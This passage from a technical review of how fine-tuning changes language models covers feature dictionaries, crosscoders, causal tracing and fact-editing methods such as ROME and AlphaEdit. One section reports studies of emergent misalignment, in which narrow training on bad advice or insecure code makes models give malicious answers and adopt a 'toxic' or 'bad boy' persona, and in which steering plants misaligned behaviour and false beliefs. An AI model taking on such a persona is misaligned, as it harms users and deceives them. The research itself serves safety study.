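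**h** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Each **d** is a direction that represents one feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. For any input, nearly all the *f* values are zero. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used such dictionaries to compare the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B before and after further fine-tuning. He trained separate copies on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The hidden states seemed to change little, and their cosine similarity to the originals never fell below 0.96. But when he passed them through a dictionary fitted to the original model, the active features differed more. After training on inference, the similarity between the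 original and new features was 0.874 at layer 7, 0.830 at layer 13 and 0.557 at layer 22.

Chopra argues that the drift must reflect a real change in the model because the dictionary stays frozen. That is right, but the change could be of several kinds. First, a cosine similarity of 0.96 still allows a sizable change, since two vectors of equal length with that similarity are 16 degrees apart and differ by 28 percent of their length. Second, these dictionaries count a feature as active only above a threshold, so small shifts in many features can produce a large drift. If the threshold is 1, for example, a feature that slips from 1.05 to 0.95 drops to zero.

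A frozen dictionary has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning adds. If fine-tuning created a direction halfway between two old entries, the dictionary would show more of both entries, or leave the new direction in the part of the hidden state that it fails to reconstruct. The drift could therefore come from new features, old features at different strengths, or a dictionary that no longer fits.

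Chopra analyzed the differences between hidden states and found that at layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variation in the change, depending on the task. Much of the effect of fine-tuning in the early layers was thus to push hidden states back or forth along one direction, which could be an old feature or a new one.

### Features that only one model seems to have

A crosscoder avoids the frozen dictionary by learning a single dictionary for both models at once. For each input, it uses the same strengths *f* for the two models but gives every feature two directions, one per model. If the chat model uses a feature and the base model doesn't, the base model's direction should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore judge exclusivity by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

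score = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / larger length).

A score near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a score near 1 means only the chat model does. For example, a chat length of 2 and a base length of 0.1 give a score of 0.975.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder of the original kind on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It classified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most were false positives, for two reasons. The training penalises long directions, which can shrink a feature's direction in the base model to zero if the feature is weaker there. The crosscoder may also reconstruct a feature in the base model from a combination of other entries, so the feature wrongly appears to be missing there.

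To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly exclusive feature they could still find in the base model's hidden states. They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text. The crosscoder trained this way had few false positives of either kind. Its chat-only features responded to things such as harmful requests, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own experiences.

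These features also affected behaviour. The researchers took the 3,176 highest-scoring features, added half of them at a time to the base model's hidden states, and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the more exclusive half closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6 percent for the less exclusive half. But even the full dictionary closed only 59 percent of the gap over whole responses, so it misses a good part of the difference between the models.

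Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. For example, their feature for the model's own experiences responds strongly to "When were you scared?" and weakly to "When are people scared?" The base model might have a feature for human fear that the chat model now also applies to itself. When a question is addressed to the model, that feature would then activate only in the chat model, and the crosscoder could list it as new.

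Two refinements from 2026 deal with the opposite error, missing features that really do differ. Ordinary crosscoders tend to use their capacity on the many features that two models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data with known answers, this version usually found more of the truly exclusive features but also produced more false positives. Features in the reserved part are exclusive by construction, so their position there is not evidence that the other model lacks them. The researchers therefore checked exclusivity separately by training a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's, using it to carry a feature across, and testing whether the feature had the same effect on behaviour. Their experiments compare unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, but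 the same check would suit a base model and its fine-tuned version.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studies fine-tuning with a narrow aim, where the changes are small. Its crosscoder has to predict the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' hidden states using only the non-shared features. It found features that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten test models, while earlier versions did so in six at most. When the crosscoder was run on two identical copies of one model, each feature's vectors for the two copies had almost equal lengths, so the method did not produce false differences.

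### The features behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model behave badly in general. For example, after training on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The trait looks new because neither the original model nor the training examples displayed it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They looked for the source of the resulting misalignment with a sparse autoencoder of 2.1 million features, trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning raised their activation on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. From the top 1,000 they selected the ten that most strongly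 caused misalignment when added to the model's hidden states. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

So the original model already had a direction that its later layers could turn into malicious answers, and narrow training made it more active. However, a dictionary trained on pretraining text can find only features that occur in such text. The experiment shows that an existing feature is enough to cause the behaviour, but it could not have detected a new feature that also contributed.

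Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time. Versions trained on good advice did so at most 0.4 percent of the time. Steering one of these versions with a single feature raised its rate to 62 percent, higher than any harmful training had. About a fifth of the features the researchers picked for their meaning caused some misalignment, while random features from the same pool almost never did. The researchers steered models fine-tuned on good advice rather than the original models, but that training is unlikely to have created a misaligned persona.

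Fine-tuning may do more than strengthen the features that cause a behavior. Vetter and colleagues found that the features whose activation rose most were not the ones that caused the most misalignment when added. Most of the features that changed were related to things like the structure of the prompt or conversation.

The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from them did. So the features probably came from ordinary writing, but making them part of the assistant's behaviour seems to require examples written as answers or in the style of a language model.

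Kassem and colleagues tested other narrow behaviours in the same way, adding each feature they found to the model as it was before the narrow training. This brought out misalignment and false beliefs that the training had planted. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, but agreed once the researchers added the feature. A planted preference for cats did not transfer, and adding its feature made the model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

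They interpret the transfer of misalignment as a sign that the original model already had the ability, but that it was inactive. That interpretation would be odd for the cake claim, which the original model didn't believe. The added direction may itself supply the information, as a sentence in the prompt would. Steering the original model shows that its later layers can already use a direction. To show that the original model also had the feature, researchers need evidence that it activates the direction on its own, which GPT-4o's dictionary provided for the toxic persona.

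### Reinforcement learning and new skills

Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the model itself produces, so it cannot reward a method the model never tries. It could still elicit a skill by making the model more often choose a method it already used occasionally. It could also compose skills by rewarding successful combinations of steps until the model reliably carries out a procedure it lacked before.

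Researchers at OpenAI found some evidence for elicitation, though of character instead of reasoning. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a reward for inaccurate answers in one of four areas, such as legal advice. It became misaligned in many of the tests, and its written reasoning sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". Because a single score per answer contains so little information, the researchers suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had. Reinforcement learning caused much more misalignment in a version of o3-mini without safety training, while safety training made no clear difference in GPT-4o fine-tuned on example answers. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it should depend more on what the model already tends to do.

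The closest evidence on composition comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on examples of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Its accuracy rose from 0.9 percent to between 60 and 67 percent. When the researchers merged the circuits for the separate operations, the merged circuit shared 69 of its 100 most important edges with the circuit for the two-step problems. The addition and multiplication circuits shared only 51 of their top 100 edges with each other. The new ability thus seems to reuse connections that serve the single steps.

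To separate the two effects in reinforcement learning, researchers could let the base model attempt each problem thousands of times. If it occasionally succeeds by the same method as the trained model, training has mainly made a rare success common. If it never does but can carry out each step alone, training has more likely taught the model to combine the steps. Counting new features would be a less direct test and would need the checks described above. Minder and colleagues found similar problems with the original kind of crosscoder in models that had been tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge.

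## Where facts are found and where they can be changed

Researchers also study fine-tuning by looking for the layers that hold a given fact. If a fact has a fixed location, they can check whether fine-tuning changes the weights there or stores new information elsewhere. But the layers where a model seems to recall a fact are often not the only layers where it can be changed, or even the best ones.

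### Causal tracing

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in 2022. Researchers use it to look for the activations through which a model recalls a fact, by running the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves its activations. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
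2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, "Space Needle", and leaves the other words alone. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but copies back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute the rest as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carries information about the fact.

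The score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

score = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

where each term is the probability of the right answer in that run. If the restored probability in the example were 0.60, the score would be 0.65. Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a grid of scores. A single MLP layer adds too little to restore the answer, so researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which blurs the result.

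Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and found the same two high-scoring places as earlier work. One is at the subject's last token, in the early-to-middle layers, where the score comes mainly from MLPs. The other is at the end of the prompt, in the upper layers, where it comes mainly from attention. The usual interpretation is that the MLPs act as an associative memory for facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Two widely used editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, rely on this interpretation and change MLP weights in the early-to-middle layers so that the model gives a different answer about the subject.

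### Tracing scores and successful edits

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best layer for editing a fact is the one where tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. On average, the tracing scores were highest in the early layers, but for many individual facts they peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT work well on GPT-J when they edit layers 4 to 9.

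The researchers then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They made each edit separately at nine layers and measured how far the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. Tracing scores were a poor guide to where edits would work. In most layers the correlation between tracing score and editing success was close to zero, and at layer 6, ROME's default, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, the tracing score alone explained 1.6 percent, and the two together explained 94.8 percent.

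A ceiling effect explains part of this result. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also did poorly in harder tests. Hase and colleagues tried MEMIT and two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to one MLP layer or five neighbouring ones. They also tested other goals, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model answer correctly when the subject was noisy. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. The link was clearest when they fine-tuned the model to answer correctly despite the noise, which closely resembles the tracing set-up, but even then tracing added only about 3 points.

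Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can outweigh what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute, because every layer adds to the same running sum. If so, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Hase and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they point out a difficulty with it. Swapping a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so the layer at which information enters should matter.

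If the explanation is right, a changed answer doesn't mean the old fact is gone. Suppose the base model retrieves Elin Berg's home in Sweden around layer 16, and a developer edits layer 6 to make the model answer "Japan". The weights that produced "Sweden" could remain intact while the new signal outweighs their contribution.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this account. They read off which word each of GPT2-XL's 48 layers would predict if it were the last. Before editing, "South", the first word of Elon Musk's birthplace, South Africa, became the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top prediction by layer 24. The new answer evidently emerged earlier in the computation than the old one had, though this is a single case.

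### What a successful edit shows

Researchers often change a component, see the expected change in behaviour, and conclude that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that this inference can be misleading. They studied Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-7B, on 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

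An earlier method chose the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs let probes best separate true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with 16 random sets of 16 heads. It worked much better on the chosen heads, which looks like strong evidence that they encode truthfulness.

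They then replaced the fixed vectors with low-rank updates to particular heads, trained to make the model favour true answers over false ones. Training the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as training the heads in every layer, but training 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also picked 24 heads at random and trained each one alone. Five of these heads each matched the result of training the heads in every layer, and the probes had not singled out any of the five. The random heads had seemed unimportant earlier only because the fixed vectors were poor edits.

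The chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection with the probabilities the model gives to set answers. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency that many heads may be able to influence, and a single fact might be harder to change from an arbitrary place in the network. Still, these edits were a small form of fine-tuning, and their success shows that fine-tuning can produce a behaviour by changing any of many parts of a network, including parts that had no evident role in it before.

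### Rewording and masked diffusion models

Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact when the prompt is worded differently. Benz and colleagues traced several wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT2-XL. The effect peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for a prompt that asked for the city, and at layer 20 for one that called the tower an iconic structure. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave peaks at layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, and the peaks tended to fall in the same general region. They suggest that tracing can indicate a range of layers but not a single layer that holds a fact.

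Park and Jo also tested tracing on two masked diffusion models: LLaDA, which learned to fill in blanks from the start, and Dream, which was converted from Qwen2.5-7B. In both, tracing pointed to the MLPs at the subject's last token, as in ordinary models, but the effect was weaker and more spread out. For facts that Dream and Qwen predicted with similar confidence, Dream's peak effect was 41 to 72 percent of Qwen's. Conversion had reorganised Dream's circuits for tasks such as Countdown, but it seems to have kept fact recall in the same general location while spreading it over more layers.

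To compare tracing with editing, Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through each model and recorded how often the edits worked. In LLaDA, the rank correlation between tracing scores and editing success across layers was 0.98, so the layers with high tracing scores were also the best to edit. In Dream it was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers, where tracing scores had fallen. Two other ways of locating facts, one using gradients and one disabling MLPs, agreed closely with tracing in both models (0.90 to 0.98), so a better method of locating facts would probably not remove the mismatch between tracing and editing in Dream.

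The high correlation in LLaDA is compatible with Hase and colleagues' findings, because Park and Jo compared average curves across layers, using different facts for tracing and editing, whereas Hase and colleagues compared scores for individual facts. In some models, tracing may show the region where edits tend to work, but not where to edit a particular fact. Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them.

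### Where fine-tuning puts new facts

An editing method changes only the layers its user selects. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, so researchers have to work out afterwards which changes matter. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* does this by mixing weight matrices from the fine-tuned and base models, and the researchers choose the mix separately for each token in the prompt. Later tokens can still attend to earlier ones, whichever weights processed them.

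Activation patching replaces a hidden state, including everything earlier layers put into it, so it is hard to tell a component that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it on. Transplanting weights avoids this problem because it leaves the existing hidden state in place and changes only the next computation.

The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 invented films starring real actors. They then gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as right if the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the prompt's last token nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two positions left accuracy near zero.

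Fine-tuned models retrieve new facts through two pathways at these positions, which the researchers call enrichment (at the name) and recall (at the last token). When only the name is processed with fine-tuned weights, the base model's later layers can still extract the co-star. Fine-tuned weights at the last token alone can also find the co-star, even though the base model processed the name without any information about the new film. The recall pathway was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT2-XL and Pythia. GPT2-XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment pathway.

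A language model trained on the fact that actor A starred with actor B usually can't name A when asked about B. The researchers used this known weakness to find the components responsible for late recall. They trained one model on each pair in a single order and another on both orders. Both learned the same kind of sentence, but only the second learned the reversed facts. In Gemma and Llama, most of this ability transferred when the researchers transplanted the weights of the MLPs and the attention output matrices at the last token, in the last quarter of the network. The other attention weights made little difference as long as the receiving model had already learned that kind of sentence.

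Late recall of this kind is like adding an entry to a table. The last layers learn to map an actor's name to a co-star, and the actor's position relative to other actors need not change. But when the pathways work together, fine-tuning also changes what the model computes at the name.

The facts came mostly from templates. In a smaller test on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, the same two positions together nearly restored the performance of fine-tuned Gemma, but each alone restored less. Mixing the weights of two models also sometimes made common words such as "the" very likely, so a transplant may fail because of this disruption rather than because a fact is missing.

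### Training only some of the layers

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, compared where a model can learn different kinds of material. They applied LoRA either to all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or to only eight early, middle or late layers. They then measured whether the model could answer direct and reworded questions about the material, apply it to new cases, and avoid applying it where it didn't belong.

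| Material | Layers trained | Direct questions | Direct, all layers trained | New cases | New cases, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new word for a known concept | Early | 97.2 | 99.7 | 40.6 | 84.9 |
| A new fact | Late | 52.1 | 89.6 | 63.1 | 82.0 |
| A cause-and-effect rule | Middle | 98.5 | 100.0 | 68.0 | 80.2 |
| A step-by-step procedure | Middle | 75.6 | 82.7 | 62.4 | 68.7 |

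*Percentage of correct answers.*

Facts were the hardest to confine to one region. Late layers were the best single region to train, but accuracy on direct questions was still far below that from training all layers. Training only the early layers reached just 32.4 percent. But training only the late layers made the model about 24 percentage points less likely to apply a fact where it didn't belong. A fifth kind of material, rules about how to respond in certain situations, had no single best region. Late layers were best for learning the response, while middle layers were better for learning when to withhold it.

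The main patterns largely held when the researchers gave the regional and full updates similar numbers of trainable parameters. In all five model families they tested, updating late layers worked better than updating early ones for applying facts to new cases. However, the choice of model explained more of the variation in the results than the kind of material did (34 percent versus 25 percent).

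These results also conflict with the editing results in a closely related model. When Park and Jo edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layers 1 to 4 worked best, whereas early layers were the worst place for LoRA to learn facts. The edit calculates what the MLPs should output at the subject's last token and then sets the weights to produce it. LoRA learns its weights by gradient descent, from eight examples per fact in the LoRA study. The best place to write a fact therefore seems to depend on the method of writing as well as on the model. The LoRA study also doesn't show where unrestricted fine-tuning would store the same facts.

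In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to see what fine-tuning changes when it can alter every layer. One of their measures, centred kernel alignment, compares how two models arrange the same texts relative to one another, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it stayed above 0.98 for roughly the first 56 of 64 layers and fell to about 0.94 at the last. The overall arrangement therefore changed little, but the measure uses one average vector per text, so it could easily miss a change in the relations between a few people or places.

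The layers whose weights change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones where training helps most. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model, the attention weights changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones. But on school mathematics problems, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 13.5 percent when LoRA changed only the last fifth of its layers, and 19 percent when it changed all of them. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.5 percent when LoRA changed only the second fifth, compared with 28 percent for all layers.

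Zhao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overwrites old information in the last layers and integrates new information with old in the middle ones. In their most direct experiment, they swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models. This changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to support such a strong conclusion.

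### The same location for different changes

Evidence about location can show which weights a change acts through, but that alone doesn't establish whether fine-tuning strengthened an old link, added a new one or moved an item within an existing arrangement, because all three could happen in the same layer.

Besides the invented films with real actors, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* used invented films with invented actors, and real films with shuffled casts. Fine-tuning had to add links between the invented actors, since the base model had none, but for the shuffled casts it had to override links the model might already have learned. The pathways looked similar in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers also have to test the base model, for example by checking which co-stars it already favoured.

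The same limit applies to unlearning methods that train only the layers where a fact seems to be.

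## Editing a single fact and the damage to related facts

Model editing shows more clearly than ordinary fine-tuning why changing one fact also disturbs related facts, because the formula for an edit gives its side effects inside the edited matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing).

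### The ROME update

An MLP layer contains two weight matrices. The first, together with a nonlinear function, turns a token's hidden state into a longer vector called a key. The second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, which the layer adds to the hidden state. ROME treats *W* as an associative memory and gives one key a new value. To change Elin Berg's home from Sweden to Japan, it needs three things:

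- **k**∗ is the key for her name. ROME puts her name at the end of 50 short random texts, computes the key at its last token in each, and takes the average.
- **v**∗ is the value that makes the model answer "Japan". Gradient descent searches for a vector that has this effect when it replaces the MLP's output at that token, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Elin Berg is a".
- *C* records which directions other keys use. It is the sum of **k****k**ᵀ over many keys **k**, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text.

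The edited matrix *W*′ must turn **k**∗ into exactly **v**∗, and it should disturb the values of other keys as little as possible. If Δ is the change to *W*, then another key's value moves by Δ**k**. The sum of the squared lengths of these movements over all the other keys is the trace of Δ*C*Δᵀ. Minimising it under the condition Δ**k**∗ = **v**∗ − *W* **k**∗ gives a matrix of the form **m**(*C*⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ, where **m** is a column vector. The condition then fixes **m**, and the result is

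*W*′ = *W* + (**v**∗ − *W* **k**∗)(*C*⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ**k**∗).

In this rank-one update, the column is the gap between the new value and the old one, and the row determines how much of that gap each key receives. Any other key **k** receives this share of the gap:

share = (*C*⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ**k** / ((*C*⁻¹**k**∗)ᵀ**k**∗).

If many old keys lie along some direction, *C*⁻¹ shrinks that direction in the row, so the edit relies on it less.

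For a small example, let *W* and *C* both be the 2×2 identity matrix, with **k**∗ = (1, 0) and **v**∗ = (0, 1). The old value is *W* **k**∗ = (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). The update is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), and the new matrix is

*W*′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The edited key now gives (0, 1), as intended. A second key, (0.8, 0.6), gave (0.8, 0.6) before the edit and now gives (0, 1.4), a change of (−0.8, 0.8), or 80 percent of the gap. If this were the key for another Swedish architect, most of the change made for Elin Berg's move to Japan would apply to him too. The key (0, 1) is at right angles to **k**∗, so the edit doesn't affect it and it still gives (0, 1).

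The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is a landmark in Seattle" and "Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle" need two separate edits.

### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit limit the side effects

ROME changes one fact at a time, and a later edit can undo an earlier one. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. It puts all the new keys into a matrix *K*₁ and all the gaps into a matrix *R*, and solves for them together:

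Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *C*₀ is the average of **kk**ᵀ over old keys, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT accepts the best compromise between new and old facts. In the example, setting *C*₀ to the identity matrix moves the edited key's output by half of the gap and the second key's output by 40 percent of it. MEMIT makes up for such shortfalls by spreading each edit over several layers, each of which makes part of the remaining change. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8.

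AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the direction of the update. It takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions along which they have almost no component, in practice the eigenvectors of their *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ matrix with eigenvalues below 0.01. It then projects the update onto these directions, which in principle leaves the values of the protected keys unchanged.

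Suppose the protected key in the example is (0.8, 0.6). The row of the update must be at right angles to this key, so it must be a multiple of (0.6, −0.8). If we ignore AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates, the row that still gives **k**∗ the full change is (1, −1.33). The protected key then receives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 percent of the change, but the key (0, 1), which ROME's update did not affect, receives −133 percent.

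| Update | Edited key (1, 0) | Key (0.8, 0.6) | Key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| MEMIT, with *C*₀ the identity | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, protecting (0.8, 0.6) | 100 | 0 | −133 |

*Percentage of the gap that each key's value receives.*

If AlphaEdit protected both of the other keys, it would have no direction left in which to make the edit. A real layer has thousands of directions, so AlphaEdit could protect many more keys before running out.

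### Many edits in a row

MEMIT works well for inserting many facts at once. Meng and colleagues used it to add 10,000 facts from a question-answering dataset to GPT-J. The model then answered 96.7 percent of them correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. When they used ROME to add the same facts one at a time, the model answered 21 percent of them correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9 percent.

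Users are more likely to add facts over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made single edits one after another in GPT-J and found that performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily under both ROME and MEMIT, though MEMIT lost only a little over a third as many of its earlier edits as ROME. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Their main dataset, CounterFact, replaces true facts with false ones, and each test checks which of the two answers the model gives a higher probability. The new answer should be more likely for an edited fact, while the old answer should remain more likely for neighbouring subjects that share it.

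| Model | Method | Edited facts | Reworded prompts | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuning | 83.3 | 67.8 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 92.2 | 72.4 | 43.4 |
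| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5 | 54.2 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

*Percentage of tests that the model passes after 2,000 edits.*

Because every test has two possible answers, a model with none of the relevant knowledge would score about 50. Both models scored close to 50 on neighbouring subjects after editing with ROME, as did Llama-3-8B after editing with MEMIT. Even AlphaEdit, with its protected directions, lowered Llama-3-8B's score on neighbouring subjects by more than 20 points.

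Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced nearly the same scores at 2,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, all four of their models scored between 45 and 52 on all three measures, which means the models could no longer distinguish the old answers from the new ones. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had returned to 98 percent on edited facts and Llama-3-8B to 69 percent, while the other two models had not recovered. The researchers suggest that the method may run out of free directions at around 5,000 edits, but they cannot say whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

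Other abilities declined too. Llama-3-8B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. At 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, a sign of damage that the two-answer tests missed. Suresh and Hariharan could not establish whether the released code or the editing itself was responsible.

The guarantee behind AlphaEdit also depends on the architecture. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B and two small Llama 3.2 models. On Gemma-2-2B, only 45 percent of the edits succeeded, probably because that model rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so the update doesn't have the effect the formula predicts.

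### Representation shattering

The formulas above describe one matrix as a table. In a network that has arranged items as a map, an edit can also disturb the arrangement that later layers use. Nishi and colleagues studied this with 2,048 invented entities placed at random in three separate rings. Each ring had its own eight relations, for the neighbours one to four places away in either direction, making 24 in total. The training data were random walks through the rings, in which each entity is followed by a relation and then by the entity that relation leads to.

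A two-layer transformer with hidden states of only 24 numbers learned 94 to 99 percent of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79 to 94 percent of questions that combined two relations in ways absent from its training data, and its hidden states formed rings.

The researchers then used ROME on the first layer's MLP to replace a true fact with a false one. For example, they might change an entity's clockwise neighbour to the entity one place further along, or four places. To measure the effect on the map, they listed the distances between all pairs of entities in the hidden states, before the edit (*D*₀) and after it (*D*₁), and calculated

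*R* = ‖*D*₁ − *D*₀‖ / ‖*D*₀‖,

where ‖*D*‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. *R* is zero if every distance stays the same. It also rises if the whole ring grows without changing shape, so it does not measure only broken geometry.

Moving a fact by one place lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and moving it by four places lowered accuracy by 75 to 78 points. Over the same range, *R* rose from about 2 to 28. The researchers call this representation shattering. Most of the change came between one place and two, where the drop in accuracy grew from about 2 points to 67 and *R* rose from about 2 to 22.

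The edit damaged the unedited rings as much as the edited one. The table shows results for one of the unedited rings and includes three newer methods for comparison. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

| Method | Loss, one place | Loss, two places | Loss, four places | *R*, four places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 77.9 | 28.7 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 70.3 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 66.1 | 7.0 |
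| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 | 6.3 |

*Loss is in percentage points of accuracy on facts from a ring that the edit did not involve.*

These figures suggest that the map and the shared matrix both contribute to the damage. With 2,048 entities in 24 dimensions, many keys must overlap, so ROME's formula predicts that an edit will spread to many of them. The amount that spreads is proportional to the gap between the old value and the new one. If the network gives neighbouring entities similar values, a move of one place creates a small gap and a longer move a larger one. This would explain why the distance along the ring matters and why the other rings are damaged too. Nishi and colleagues did not test this directly, though they also name overlap between unrelated facts as a cause of the fragility.

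Accuracy fell by about 22 points on average even when the researchers used ROME to correct facts that the model had learned wrongly. The loss on an uninvolved ring was 6.5 points with MEMIT and 2 points with PMET. ROME's effect varied a lot between corrections, with some preserving both the rings and the accuracy and others destroying both. Across these edits, *R* accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in accuracy loss (*r*² = 0.905).

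*R* is less reliable for comparing methods. After a four-place edit, MEMIT's distortion was about a quarter of ROME's, but MEMIT lost nearly as much accuracy.

### Months of the year in Llama 3

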